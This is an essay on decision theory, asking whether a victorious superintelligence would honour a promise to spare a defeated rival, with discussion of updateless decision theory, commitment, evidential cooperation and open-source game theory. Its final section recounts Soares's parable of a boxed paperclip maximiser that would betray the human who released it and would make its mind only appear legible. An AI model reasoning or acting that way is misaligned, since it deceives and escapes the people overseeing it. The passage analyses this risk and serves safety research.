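Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a small version of the problem. A traveller with no money on him is dying in the desert. A selfish driver will take him to town if she expects him to pay her $1,000 when they arrive, and she is very good at judging whether he will. Once they are in town, she has no way to make him pay.

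Suppose that she judges correctly 99 per cent of the time, and that dying is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000. His prospects are then:

EV(he would pay) = 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

EV(he would not pay) = 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

It is far better to be a traveller who would pay. But a traveller who follows causal decision theory keeps the money once he is in town, because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. An evidential traveller keeps it too, because he already knows he was rescued and paying would give him no new evidence about it. Unless they can bind themselves in advance, both reach town only when the driver makes a mistake.

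The simulated rival in Alexander's story cites this puzzle, but the winner of a mercy bargain is in a harder position than the traveller. The traveller is alive because he was willing to pay, while the winner has received nothing from the loser. Its merciful policy would have helped it only if it had lost.

### A coin that has already landed

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a LessWrong post, describes a puzzle that shares this feature. Omega, an honest being that predicts choices reliably, tells an agent that it tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The agent learns about the game only after the toss and will never meet Omega again.

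Paying now loses $100 and gains nothing. Before the toss, though, an agent that would refuse could expect $0, and one that would pay could expect

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

Even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly, the policy of paying has the higher expected value as long as Omega is right more than 50.5% of the time, both about agents who would pay and about agents who would refuse.

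The mercy bargain has the same parts:

| Counterfactual mugging | Mercy bargain |
|---|---|
| The coin toss | Which machine turns out stronger |
| Paying $100 on tails | Sparing the loser after winning |
| Receiving $10,000 on heads | Being spared after losing |
| Omega's prediction | The link between the two machines' policies |

With even odds, square-root utility and a 1 per cent share, the sum for mercy is 0.5 × (−0.005) + 0.5 × 0.1, or about 0.047. The insurance formula gave the same gain.

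The comparison is weakest in the last row of the table. Nesov stipulates that Omega is honest and would have paid. A rival superintelligence would have to keep a promise of its own that required a sacrifice. Whether the rival's policy depends on the winner's is a separate question from whether the winner should keep its word.

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent should refuse to pay Omega under causal and evidential decision theory, but pay under updateless decision theory. An evidential agent refuses because it has already seen the coin land tails, so paying can't be evidence that it will get $10,000. In Newcomb's problem, the same agent takes only one box because it doesn't yet know what is in the opaque box, so its choice can still be evidence about the contents. A winning machine has also seen the result, so taking correlated choices into account is not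 enough to make it merciful.

Some of Nesov's readers found paying absurd, because the coin had already landed and the agent had lost. One reply was to imagine the other outcome, in which Omega tells the agent that it would have handed over $10,000 but worked out that the agent would have refused to pay $100. The agent would then wish it had been disposed to pay. This is a persuasive reason to want that disposition in advance, but it leaves open whether the agent should still pay once the coin has landed tails.

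Alexander's April Fools' essay adapts a version in which God asks for $5 and would have given $1,000,000 into a case for charity. A poor person tells a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich. Before that, the poor person had resolved to be generous if rich, provided the other would have done the same. Alexander thinks that anyone who pays God should be inclined to give here too, and that the argument comes close to Rawls's veil of ignorance. He admits that it skips over whether the poor person can really predict the rich one, and whether either of them resolved anything before knowing who was poor.

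The comparison with Rawls also shows how unusual an agent that pays Omega is. It acts on an agreement that it never made but would have made, and Dworkin thought such agreements couldn't bind anyone. If superintelligences are like this, a hypothetical contract is enough to protect the loser; otherwise, the winner needs some other reason to comply.

### Tying one's own hands

The obvious remedy is to change the incentives in advance. Nesov mentions a contract with a third party under which the agent loses $1,000 if it fails to pay Omega the $100. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017), a paper about choices among copies of an agent, lists other ways to control a future self. An agent can leave money in escrow, make a public commitment or have itself physically restrained, as Ulysses did. If it has access to its own motives or decision algorithm, it can rewire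 them. It might also resolve to be consistent and make the effort. Armstrong adds that none of this works on a later self that has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences.

Two superintelligences that have not met share no court or escrow agent, and the stronger could probably overpower any third party nearby. A more promising method for a machine on its own is to rewrite itself so that it will keep its word. An agent that follows causal decision theory would often want to do this, but Soares and Fallenstein show that the timing of the rewrite severely limits what it gains.

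Their example is an agent that follows causal decision theory and is about to play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. If it can rewrite itself before it is copied, it should make itself cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 points instead of 1. If it misses that chance and each copy can rewrite itself afterwards, then under causal decision theory neither should, because each now treats the other's choice as out of its control and prefers to defect. The goal and the game are the same as before, but rewriting itself no longer causes the other player to cooperate.

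Soares and Fallenstein conclude that, at any time t, a causal agent would turn itself into one that always acts as the original agent, reasoning causally at time t, would have wanted. The new agent does well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins after t, but does as badly as before in those that began earlier.

They illustrate the cost with a blackmail case. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy agent's original source code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million to stop it. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. After the researcher obtains the code but before the virus is released, the agent can rewrite itself so that it never pays. It should do so, since the researcher would foresee the rewrite from the original code and give up. But causal reasoning treats the researcher's prediction as settled,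 because it is based on the old code, which the rewrite can't affect. If blackmail is coming anyway, paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The agent might even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

An older rival that modelled 9-tsiak before 9-tsiak existed is in the researcher's position. Even if 9-tsiak committed itself to mercy in its first millisecond, by causal reasoning the commitment would come too late to influence that rival's policy. It could influence only rivals that later observe 9-tsiak or inspect its rewritten code.

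### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that keeping a costly agreement can be rational even without enforcement. He distinguished "straightforward maximisers", who take the best available option on each occasion, from "constrained maximisers", who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return. If people can partly read one another's dispositions, constrained maximisers get opportunities to cooperate that straightforward maximisers don't. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser and then to act as one.

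How well constrained maximisers do depends on how accurately people can read each other's dispositions. Take the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, where mutual defection brings 1 point each, and suppose half the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability m, and otherwise both defect. Each mistakes a straightforward maximiser for another constrained maximiser with probability e. A constrained maximiser then averages 1 + 0.5m − 0.5e and a straightforward one averages 1 + e, so the constrained one does better only if m is more than three times e. If only a tenth of the population are constrained, m must be more than eleven times e. Agents that have never observed each other would have to reach this accuracy by reasoning alone.

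In the 1990s Gauthier narrowed his claim. An agent should carry out a plan only if it still expects to do better by doing so than it would have done had it never adopted the plan. The hitchhiker passes this test, because being alive and $1,000 poorer is better than being dead. The winner of a single, decisive contest fails it, because without a merciful policy it would have kept everything. An agent that pays Omega would also fail. A machine that expects many contests, and has already survived a few of them through others' mercy, might pass. But under this test the winner of a one-off contest should break its promise, which makes the test less useful for this bargain than Gauthier's reputation as a defender of promise-keeping suggests.

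### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Updateless decision theory has no separate step in which the agent binds itself. A policy here means a complete rule that specifies an act for each thing the agent might observe. The agent scores policies with the probabilities that it had before its evidence arrived:

EU(policy) = sum over worlds of P₀(world) × U(outcome in that world if the agent has this policy)

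P₀ is the prior, the probabilities from before the evidence. The agent finds the policy with the highest score and does what that policy prescribes for its actual situation. In Nesov's puzzle, "pay on tails" scores $4,950 and "refuse on tails" scores $0, so the agent pays when it sees tails. It knows that the coin landed tails, but it doesn't use that knowledge to choose a new policy.

Nesov complained that precommitment comes too late for anyone who first hears of the game after the coin toss. An updateless agent avoids this problem because it doesn't need to know about the game in advance. A machine that had never thought about mercy until its rival was defeated could still work out which policy would have scored best under its prior, and follow it.

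Soares and Fallenstein separate two ideas within this rule. The first is to choose policies instead of single acts, which they trace partly to Gauthier. The second is to count everything that follows logically from the choice, including what happens in other minds that run or predict the same reasoning. An agent with only the first idea still pays in the blackmail case, because it treats the researcher's model of its old code as independent of its policy. A machine needs both ideas if it is to be merciful without a signal. Functional decision theory starts from the second idea, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that their preferred version also chooses among policies.

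### The case against keeping it

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) challenges the idea that an agent can simply decide to keep such a promise. A billionaire offers someone $1 million for *intending*, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of illness but no lasting harm. If a reliable brain scanner detects the intention, the money arrives in the morning, hours before the toxin is due, and the person may keep it without drinking. The rules forbid hypnosis, side bets and other tricks that would create a new reason to drink.

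The hard part of the offer is forming the intention. By the afternoon the person will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make them ill. Anyone who realizes this at midnight expects not to drink, and it's hard to see how someone can intend to do what they expect not to do. Kavka concluded that reasons for having an intention are not enough, because an intention depends on reasons for the act itself. If the same is true of superintelligences, one that sees no reason to spare a loser can't sincerely resolve to do so, however much it would gain from the resolution.

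A machine that can edit its own code can make the later act certain without first finding a reason for it, which Kavka's rules forbid people to do. Gauthier rejected Kavka's conclusion, arguing that drinking the toxin is rational because someone who drinks and is rich does better than someone who never formed the intention. The billionaire's scanner checks only what the person intends at midnight, but a rival that predicts what a machine will do after winning won't reward an intention that the machine later abandons.

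Causal decision theorists also answer that it can be rational to become an agent that then acts irrationally. Parfit gave the example of a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane so that a robber's threats won't work on him. Taking the drug is rational, even though what he does under its influence is not. In the same way, a causal theorist can approve of a machine that programs itself for mercy while denying that mercy is rational once it has won. Causal theorists explain the wealth of one-boxers in the same way. Schwarz supports this explanation with "Newcomb's Revenge", a case in which the demon gives the million to agents disposed to two-box. If one-boxers' winnings showed that one-boxing was rational, two-boxers' winnings here should show the same for two-boxing.

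If the winner really did rewrite itself to keep its promise, it treats the defeated machine the same way whether or not philosophers would call it rational. The dispute over rationality matters when the winner never rewrote itself, or when only a policy older than the rewrite could have influenced the rival. In those cases, a winner that follows causal decision theory takes everything, while one that follows updateless decision theory doesn't.

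*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) contains the most careful criticism of the causal theorist's answer. Meacham examines a defence of standard decision theory by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, which he calls the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a theory's bad results don't count against it if they occur only for agents that can't bind themselves.

In one of their cases, which involves no predictor, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers them all to Eve within two minutes, one by one and faster and faster. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. But if she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, a loss of 10. Each further piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the rest, so she takes them all and ends up at −9. If she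 could bind herself at the start, she would stop after some finite number.

Arntzenius and his colleagues blame Eve's inability to bind herself, not the theory. Meacham objects that an Eve who can bind herself has extra options, so she faces a different decision problem, and her success there doesn't excuse the theory's advice to an Eve who can't. He points out that omniscience would be useful too, but we still have to judge a theory by its advice to agents who lack it.

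Meacham's cohesive decision theory weakens the excuse by showing that a theory can save such agents. Under this theory, an agent scores each complete strategy by its own *initial* probabilities and utilities, then performs the act that the best strategy prescribes now, so it does what it would have bound itself to do. This is very close to the updateless rule, though Meacham arrives at it from a debate about Eve and Newcomb's boxes. He doesn't claim that it is the best theory overall. Because it scores strategies as though the agent will follow them, it implies that an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar should go there and not drink, even if he believes that he will probably drink once inside.

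A superintelligence that isn't sure of its own future conduct may fail to keep its promise, like an alcoholic who resolves not to drink and later does. It may rate the policy of agreeing and then sparing the loser very highly, yet still take everything when the time comes if part of it reasons causally. A rival that predicts this has no reason to treat it as merciful.

### How far back the prior goes

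The share that the updateless rule leaves the loser depends on the prior. Suppose that a machine with square-root utility first estimates its chances after looking at the night sky, and puts its probability of being the stronger at 99.9 per cent. With that prior, it would leave the loser 0.0001 per cent. If it instead reasons from an earlier state in which it had even odds, it would leave half, about 500,000 times as much.

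Meacham considers several ways to fix the starting point. An agent could use the first probabilities it actually had, but he finds this arbitrary. For a machine, they would depend on how its makers started it up. If 9-tsiak's builders had included a star catalogue and a theory of how often civilisations arise, its first probabilities would already reflect much of the evidence about its strength. Meacham prefers "ur-priors", the probabilities an agent ought to have with no evidence at all. On one view, everyone has the same correct ur-prior, but on another, agents may reasonably start from different ones. Two machines with different ur-priors could both keep their word and still disagree about how much the loser should get.

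An updateless 9-tsiak sets aside its evidence about the world but still wants A. It looks for the policy that would produce the most A across all the worlds its prior allows, including those in which another machine won. It can therefore care about being spared in a world it knows isn't its own.

An earlier prior has to include more strange possibilities. A reader of Nesov's post invented "No-mega", an equally honest being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent is about to meet one or the other, with probability q of meeting No-mega. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − q) and refusing is worth $10,000 × q, so refusing is better if q is above about 33 per cent. Other readers answered that a being with the opposite habit is just as likely as No-mega, so the two cancel out.

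That answer assumes a prior that treats the two alike, which the updateless rule does not guarantee. The objection seems weaker for mercy than for Omega. A machine that might lose has an obvious motive to treat merciful agents well, while it is hard to think of a common motive for rewarding ruthless ones. But this argument depends on what superintelligences are likely to want, and a machine with an unusual enough prior could reject it.

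Logical facts cause a different difficulty. Suppose Omega checks whether the trillionth decimal digit of pi is even instead of tossing a coin. A person who has never calculated the digit can treat this as a fair coin, but a perfect reasoner can't, because the digit follows from mathematics it has always known, and its prior never gave the other outcome any probability. Real machines start without knowing the digit but may work it out before Omega asks them for money. To keep the policy they would have chosen earlier, they must decide as if they had not done the calculation.

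Which machine is stronger might be partly a question of this kind. A superintelligence could perhaps deduce from physics and computer science that its design beats any likely rival's. If it does so before it thinks about mercy, there may be no earlier moment when it considered its chances and was unsure of them. It can't set aside all its logical knowledge, because it needs some to work out what a policy would lead to. It must therefore use some of that knowledge and set aside the rest, and the updateless rule doesn't specify which. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein reported that no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty existed.

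### Learning that one had overlooked something

An agent may also never have thought of a possibility, such as the existence of other superintelligences, so its prior gave that possibility no probability to return to. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) addresses this problem. It responds to the worry that commitment races, in which each side gains by binding itself first, could push early AI systems to fix a policy before they know what they are choosing between.

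An open-minded agent treats a new hypothesis differently from new evidence. It keeps its policy when it sees that the coin landed tails. But when it realises that No-mega could exist, it works out what its prior should have been if it had thought of No-mega from the start, and checks whether its policy is still the best under that prior. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes this approach as an attempt to let an updateless agent learn in some respects without fully updating on what it observes.

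This proposal favours mercy even from a machine that thinks of rivals only after conquering its galaxy. The machine should still revise its prior to include worlds in which a rival arose first, and adopt whatever policy would have been best across all of them.

The same freedom could let a winner escape its promise. After promising mercy, it might think of a kind of agent that spares only the ruthless. If it decides that its prior should have given such agents a high enough probability, it may withdraw the promise, just as an agent should refuse Omega if No-mega has more than a 33 per cent chance. A loser therefore has reason to fear a winner that is good at imagining new kinds of agent. The Center on Long-Term Risk's model takes the prior as an input and leaves open how an agent should set it each time its awareness grows. A rival therefore can't use the model to predict how a machine will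 revise its prior, only how the machine should act on the revision.

The Center also proves that in some decision problems, an agent can't both have the best policy under its revised prior and be safe from exploitation as its awareness grows. It therefore defines two kinds of open-minded agent, each of which guarantees one of these properties. It prefers the kind that always has the best policy, even though others can sometimes exploit such an agent.

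### Enforcement, and promising too soon

Human governments are not updateless agents, so Forethought looks for more ordinary ways to enforce its proposed bargain between the United States and China. Enforcement is difficult because, as with two superintelligences, a power that is confident of taking everything has little reason to worry about sanctions or its reputation.

One option is for the two powers to grow at the same pace, so that each can answer small violations before they become large. This can work if each can observe the other's strength, no single betrayal is decisive, and both care enough about the future. A merciful policy is for cases in which a single betrayal can already be decisive. Another option is to limit the deal to a category such as resources that will be useful within 20 years and then renegotiate, much as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after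 30 years. However, both sides might race to be stronger by the time the deal expires. The powers could also build a joint military force run by AI systems that enforce the treaty, or merge more and more of their functions, as the members of the European Union did with trade and currency. All of these options require the parties to be in contact before either has won.

The remaining option is the one a machine could use alone. Each power could hand authority to AI systems that carry out the deal even against the interests of the government that built them, or that damage their own side if it cheats. But the other side must be able to check that these systems do what their owner claims, and Forethought admits that this could be difficult even with inspections. Superintelligences that have never met would have to predict each other's enforcement systems the same way they predict each other's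 policies. Forethought is unsure whether even the great powers could make such a deal hold, though it is more hopeful than not.

Forethought also worries that people might bind themselves before they are wise enough. Society doesn't let children sign long-term employment contracts, because they may not understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people, struggling with hyperinflation and new to share markets, quickly sold theirs for trivial sums. Forethought distinguishes this kind of regret from that of someone who buys insurance and never needs it, since buying the insurance may still have been the right decision. Most of the Russians who sold would have judged the sale a mistake even based only on what could have been known at the time.

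The worry applies fairly strongly to 9-tsiak, which binds itself within moments of waking up, relying on the promise of a rival it imagined. Forethought's safeguards include a clause that cancels a deal if an agreed future AI model finds that the deal was badly conceived from the start. This resembles open-minded updatelessness, since it lets a party correct its earlier reasoning but not back out merely because it won. In the mercy bargain, however, the winner may be the only one left to apply the clause, and it would benefit from finding mistakes in the deal.

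A cap on how much can be promised is harder to abuse than an escape clause. Forethought suggests that nobody should be able to stake more than, say, 10 per cent of their future resources. A machine that promises a loser at most 0.01 per cent of what it wins can lose no more than that by keeping a foolish promise, so it has less need of an escape clause.

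## How strangers' policies can depend on each other

Suppose a machine commits to mercy and tells nobody. If its rivals would behave the same way without that commitment, only the machines it defeats benefit. The machine itself benefits only if some rivals would spare a merciful machine but not a ruthless one.

The insurance formula can be adapted to show how strong this link must be. Let d be the chance that a stronger rival would spare the agent if the agent has the policy, minus the chance that it would do so if the agent lacks it. As before, p is the agent's chance of being the stronger, c is the utility the winner gives up and b is the utility the loser gains. The policy pays when

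d × b / c > p / (1−p)

The original formula assumed that d was 1. With even odds, square-root utility and a 1 per cent share, b/c is about 20, so d has to be above roughly 0.05 for the promise to be worth making. A smaller share raises b/c, so an agent with this utility can compensate for a low d by promising less. At even odds, it would promise half when d is 1, about 1 per cent when d is 0.1, 0.01 per cent when d is 0.01, and nothing when d is 0.

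A causal agent counts only the part of d that its own policy would cause. An evidential agent counts any correlation, and a logical agent counts the part that comes from shared reasoning or prediction. Two strangers' policies might be linked because the strangers reason alike, because one can read the other's program, or because one can model the other without having seen it.

### Reasoning alike

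In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tested the first idea on his friends and colleagues. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives a simplified version. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without consulting each other. Each C adds $2 to everyone else's payment, and each D adds $5 to the sender's own. D always pays the sender $5 more, but if all twenty choose it, each gets $5 instead of the $38 (19 × $2) they would each get if everyone chose C.

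Hofstadter argued that rational people who know the others are rational too should answer C. A schoolchild who divides 507 by 13 works out the answer rather than choosing it, and anyone else who does the division correctly will also get 39. If the letter poses a problem with one rational answer, all twenty people will find it, so the only possible results are $38 each and $5 each. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

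Shared rationality alone doesn't establish that the rational choice is to cooperate (C). Standard game theory also expects rational players in a symmetric game to choose alike, and concludes that they will all defect (D). Before deciding what to do, a superrational player takes into account that the players will choose alike. Two players who both reason this way will cooperate, but a player who does so alone has no reason to expect cooperation from the other.

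Oesterheld therefore prefers to argue from similar ways of thinking, which can vary in degree. In the letter game, C is better if choosing it raises the chance that each other person chooses C by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. He doubts that people on Earth are often similar enough to predict one another with near certainty.

The participants must also have similar reasons for acting. Oesterheld imagines a participant called Dennis who decides that the rational rule is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The others have no reason to adopt that rule, but someone called Dana might well adopt one that exempts Dana. Dennis's attempt to exempt himself is therefore evidence that the others will exempt themselves too. An act done only for some reason X is no evidence of what agents who don't care about X will do.

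A machine's mercy is therefore evidence about only some other machines. If it spares its rivals because its makers happened to give it a gentle temperament, that is not evidence about machines with other makers. A machine that shows mercy because it followed the argument for advance mercy provides evidence only about other machines that consider the same argument.

Knowing too much about the other players can stop a player's own choice from being evidence about theirs. In another of Oesterheld's cases, a postal worker who predicts the replies almost perfectly tells each player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice now provides almost no further evidence about the others, so defecting is better, as it would be if the postal worker had predicted that everyone else would cooperate. Since all the players hear such predictions and reason this way, most of them do defect.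 A superintelligence that has just captured its rival and read its memory is in the same position, because it no longer needs its own choice as evidence of what the rival would have done. Oesterheld's remedy is to be updateless about such news, which means following the policy that seemed best before hearing it.

### Weak links in a very large universe

Oesterheld applies the letter game to a universe or multiverse large enough to contain enormous numbers of civilisations, most of them forever out of contact. Many have different goals, and some could advance another's goal with little sacrifice of their own. If an agent that reasons in this way helps others when doing so requires little sacrifice, its choice is evidence that distant agents who reason similarly are helping with its own goals. The idea is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's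 *Overview* lists work on it up to 2025, though the Center doesn't currently treat it as a research priority.

The large number of agents is meant to make up for weak correlation. Suppose that 99.99 per cent of agents' decisions are uncorrelated with one's own, but a billion others are correlated. If cooperating raises the chance that each of those billion agents cooperates by one percentage point, one can expect ten million more cooperators. Oesterheld also doesn't expect many agents to do the opposite of what one does. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A does the same as C, so opposition can't be the rule in a large group.

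Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, turned the idea into a formal model. Each agent has a type, which fixes its goal and its options. Agents don't know each other's types but have beliefs about them, and each agent's utility is the sum of what all the agents contribute to its goal. To check whether a cooperative plan improves on everyone serving only their own goals, an agent of type t asks whether

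own change + (n−1) × sum over types t′ of P(t′ | t) × G(t′, t) ≥ 0

The first term is the effect of the agent's own switch to the plan on its own goal, which is usually a loss. There are n agents, P(t′ | t) is the probability that an agent of type t assigns to any given other agent being of type t′, and G(t′, t) is what goal t gains when an agent of type t′ switches. The sum includes other agents of type t, whose G is usually negative because they also make sacrifices. The plan qualifies if the condition holds for every type.

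Take 101 machines, of which some maximise A and the rest make paperclips. Under the plan, each gives up 1 unit of its own goal to produce 3 units of the other. If an A-maximiser thinks each of the other machines is equally likely to be of either type, its total is

−1 + 100 × (0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 3) = 99

and the same sum holds for a paperclip maximiser, so the plan qualifies. If each type thinks that only 20 per cent of the others have the other goal, the total is −1 + 100 × (0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3) = −21, and it fails.

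Some machines may not reason in the relevant way at all. In Treutlein's treatment, this reduces the weight of each type in the sum. If only a tenth of the machines of *either* type reason that way, the total in the even case falls from 99 to 9, which is still positive, and with more machines it would be larger. But suppose an A-maximiser is sure that other A-maximisers reason as it does and thinks that only a tenth of paperclip maximisers do. The total is then

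−1 + 100 × (0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.1 × 3) = −36

In a large population, weak correlation therefore doesn't defeat the case for cooperation unless it is weak mainly with agents that have different goals, the only ones worth trading with. Oesterheld considers the objection that people correlate only with near-copies of themselves, who would share most of their goals anyway. He answers that a decision theory is compatible with almost any set of values, so agents with very different goals could still decide in the same way. This argument supports the possibility of correlation between such agents but doesn't establish how strong it would be.

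Even when the correlation is perfect, doubts about whether agents with other goals exist shrink the deal quickly. Treutlein works through two cases with two types. The table shows how much each type gains over serving only itself, according to his formulas, with a billion units of resources in the logarithmic case:

| Belief that another agent has the other goal | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
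|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

In the square-root case, halving a small belief cuts the gain to about a quarter. The agent is less likely to meet a partner, and any partner gives less because it has the same doubts. Treutlein calls this a "double decrease", after an observation by Armstrong.

Treutlein's model shows that cooperation can be stable, but it doesn't predict that agents will cooperate. It uses Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, a set of beliefs about everyone's actions under which each agent's action is the best one given what that action implies about the others' actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both dependency equilibria. Treutlein also proves that if the agents' actions are uncorrelated, only the ordinary equilibria remain, and under his assumptions each agent in them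 serves its own goal. He says he doesn't address what makes decisions dependent or how anyone could tell whether they are.

The large numbers may not help with mercy either. When two machines with different goals meet, n is 2 and the condition becomes −1 + 3d ≥ 0, so the link d must be at least one third. A winner can count other encounters only if it cares about its goal in places it will never reach. If 9-tsiak wants A everywhere, it benefits when strangers in other galaxies spare defeated A-maximisers, but it doesn't benefit if it wants A only where it can measure A.

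### Reading the other side's program

A more concrete link exists if each side can see how the other decides. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which players submit programs to act for them, and each program can read the other's source code before acting. Choosing a program is then itself a game. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) defines a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

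The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, two copies of this program cooperate and get 2 points each. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1. Even a causal agent would submit the program if it expected the other player to, because submitting a different one would *cause* the other program to defect.

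The drawback is that the match must be exact. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a program that defects against a copy of itself because the copy's code has one extra comment, which has no effect on what the copy does. Two superintelligences designed by different species would fail this test even if both were merciful.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses mathematical proof in place of exact matching. A program called FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise, it defects. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other, so it seems just as consistent for both to find no proof and defect as for both to find a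 proof and cooperate.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out. It concerns formal systems strong enough to reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) applies the theorem to two copies of FairBot, and the same steps work for two versions, X and Y, that different people wrote in different ways:

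1. Let S be the statement "X and Y cooperate with each other".
2. Suppose that a proof of S exists. X would find it, learn that Y cooperates, and so cooperate. Y would do the same, which would make S true.
3. Step 2 relies only on what the two programs do, so the formal system can prove it. The system therefore proves "if S is provable, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves S.
5. A proof of S therefore exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

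FairBot is also hard to exploit. If the other program always defects, a sound proof system cannot prove that the program cooperates, so FairBot defects as well. FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it would gain more by defecting. The version above needs unlimited time to search for proofs, but the 2016 paper extends Löb's theorem to programs that search only for proofs of limited length.

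Reading code has proved difficult in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which people submitted programs to play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. In the paper's own game, players write their strategies in ordinary prose and a language model interprets them, so it can identify two strategies as conditionally cooperative even when their wording differs. But this requires a shared interpreter, which two superintelligences that have never met don't have.

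Players who can read each other's programs can still end up with the bad outcome. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion* points out that any ordinary equilibrium remains an equilibrium when each player replaces their action with a program that always takes it. Two programs that always defect are therefore in equilibrium, since neither player would gain by replacing only their own.

### Modelling a machine that nobody has seen

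A program that can't analyse another's code might run it to see what it does. Two programs that do this to each other fall into the regress that Critch avoids by using arguments instead of simulations. Another solution is a program that cooperates outright with some small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, one of the nested runs eventually cooperates, and each run above it copies that move. With ε = 0.01, this takes 100 runs on average. A player who submits a program that always defects against this one gets 1 + 2ε = 1.02 points on average, compared with 2 points for cooperating.

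Both solutions require information about how the other player decides. The players in Alexander's April Fools' essay had perfect simulations of each other's brains, but 9-tsiak has no copy of its rival's program and must guess it from general knowledge. It has to work out which superintelligences probably exist, what they want and how they decide before it can predict how they would respond to its policy.

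A superintelligence has little evidence about what strangers value. It knows its own makers, the laws of physics and perhaps something about how life evolves. Oesterheld suggests using evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution to guess distant agents' values, but claims only weak evidence for the results. In Treutlein's model, these guesses are the probabilities P(t′ | t), and the model assumes that all agents would start from the same prior. He warns that without this assumption the gains could shrink further, or the analysis could break down completely. If there are nearly as many types as agents, each agent has few potential partners of any one type, and the advantage of large numbers may disappear.

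The guesses are also hard to separate from the decision. To choose a policy, 9-tsiak needs to know how a rival would respond, but the rival is trying to predict 9-tsiak at the same time. Treutlein observes that an agent can't first settle its beliefs about the others and then choose, because committing to respond in a certain way may change what it should believe. He thinks trade by mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems.

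A promise is made by one machine, but a prediction made before contact is about a kind of machine. Suppose a rival concludes from theory that machines like 9-tsiak are usually merciful. If 9-tsiak privately makes itself an exception, the rival's prediction stays the same, and 9-tsiak loses nothing by being ruthless. But if it does so because of an argument that any similar machine would also find, many machines would be exceptions, a good theory would predict this, and 9-tsiak would lose something. The prediction can therefore depend on reasoning that 9-tsiak shares with other machines, but not on its quirks.

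### The paperclipper in the box

Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, argues that people often overlook how much this kind of dependence requires. He disputes the belief that agents with a logical decision theory are naturally friendly to one another. In his parable, someone fills a box with $1 million without predicting anything, so an agent that would take one box in Newcomb's problem takes both. It would also defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, if it never expected to face anything else.

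Soares's main case is a machine that wants only paperclips and is locked in a box. A human holds the key and offers to release it in return for half the universe. Soares thinks a real superintelligence would manipulate its way out, but he sets this aside. The human studies the machine's code, doesn't fully understand it, and puts the chance that it will keep the bargain at 50 per cent. The bargain is therefore worth a quarter of the universe on average, which seems better than waiting for the next dangerous machine, so the human opens the box.

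The machine then has no reason to keep the bargain. Let r₁ be the chance that the human releases it if it would later keep the bargain, and r₀ the chance if it would later betray the human. Keeping the bargain gives it half the universe with probability r₁, and betrayal gives it the whole universe with probability r₀. It should keep the bargain only if r₁ is more than twice r₀. But the human would have released a traitor whose code looked the same, for the same reasons, so the two chances are equal.

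Soares adds that the machine has to consider whether the human would have decided differently about releasing it if it were going to act differently. The human's general skill at telling machines apart isn't enough, even though people shown many designs might well approve trustworthy ones more often than treacherous ones. A machine that would keep the bargain has an incentive to make its mind easy to read, but it has an even stronger incentive to make its mind only look easy to read.

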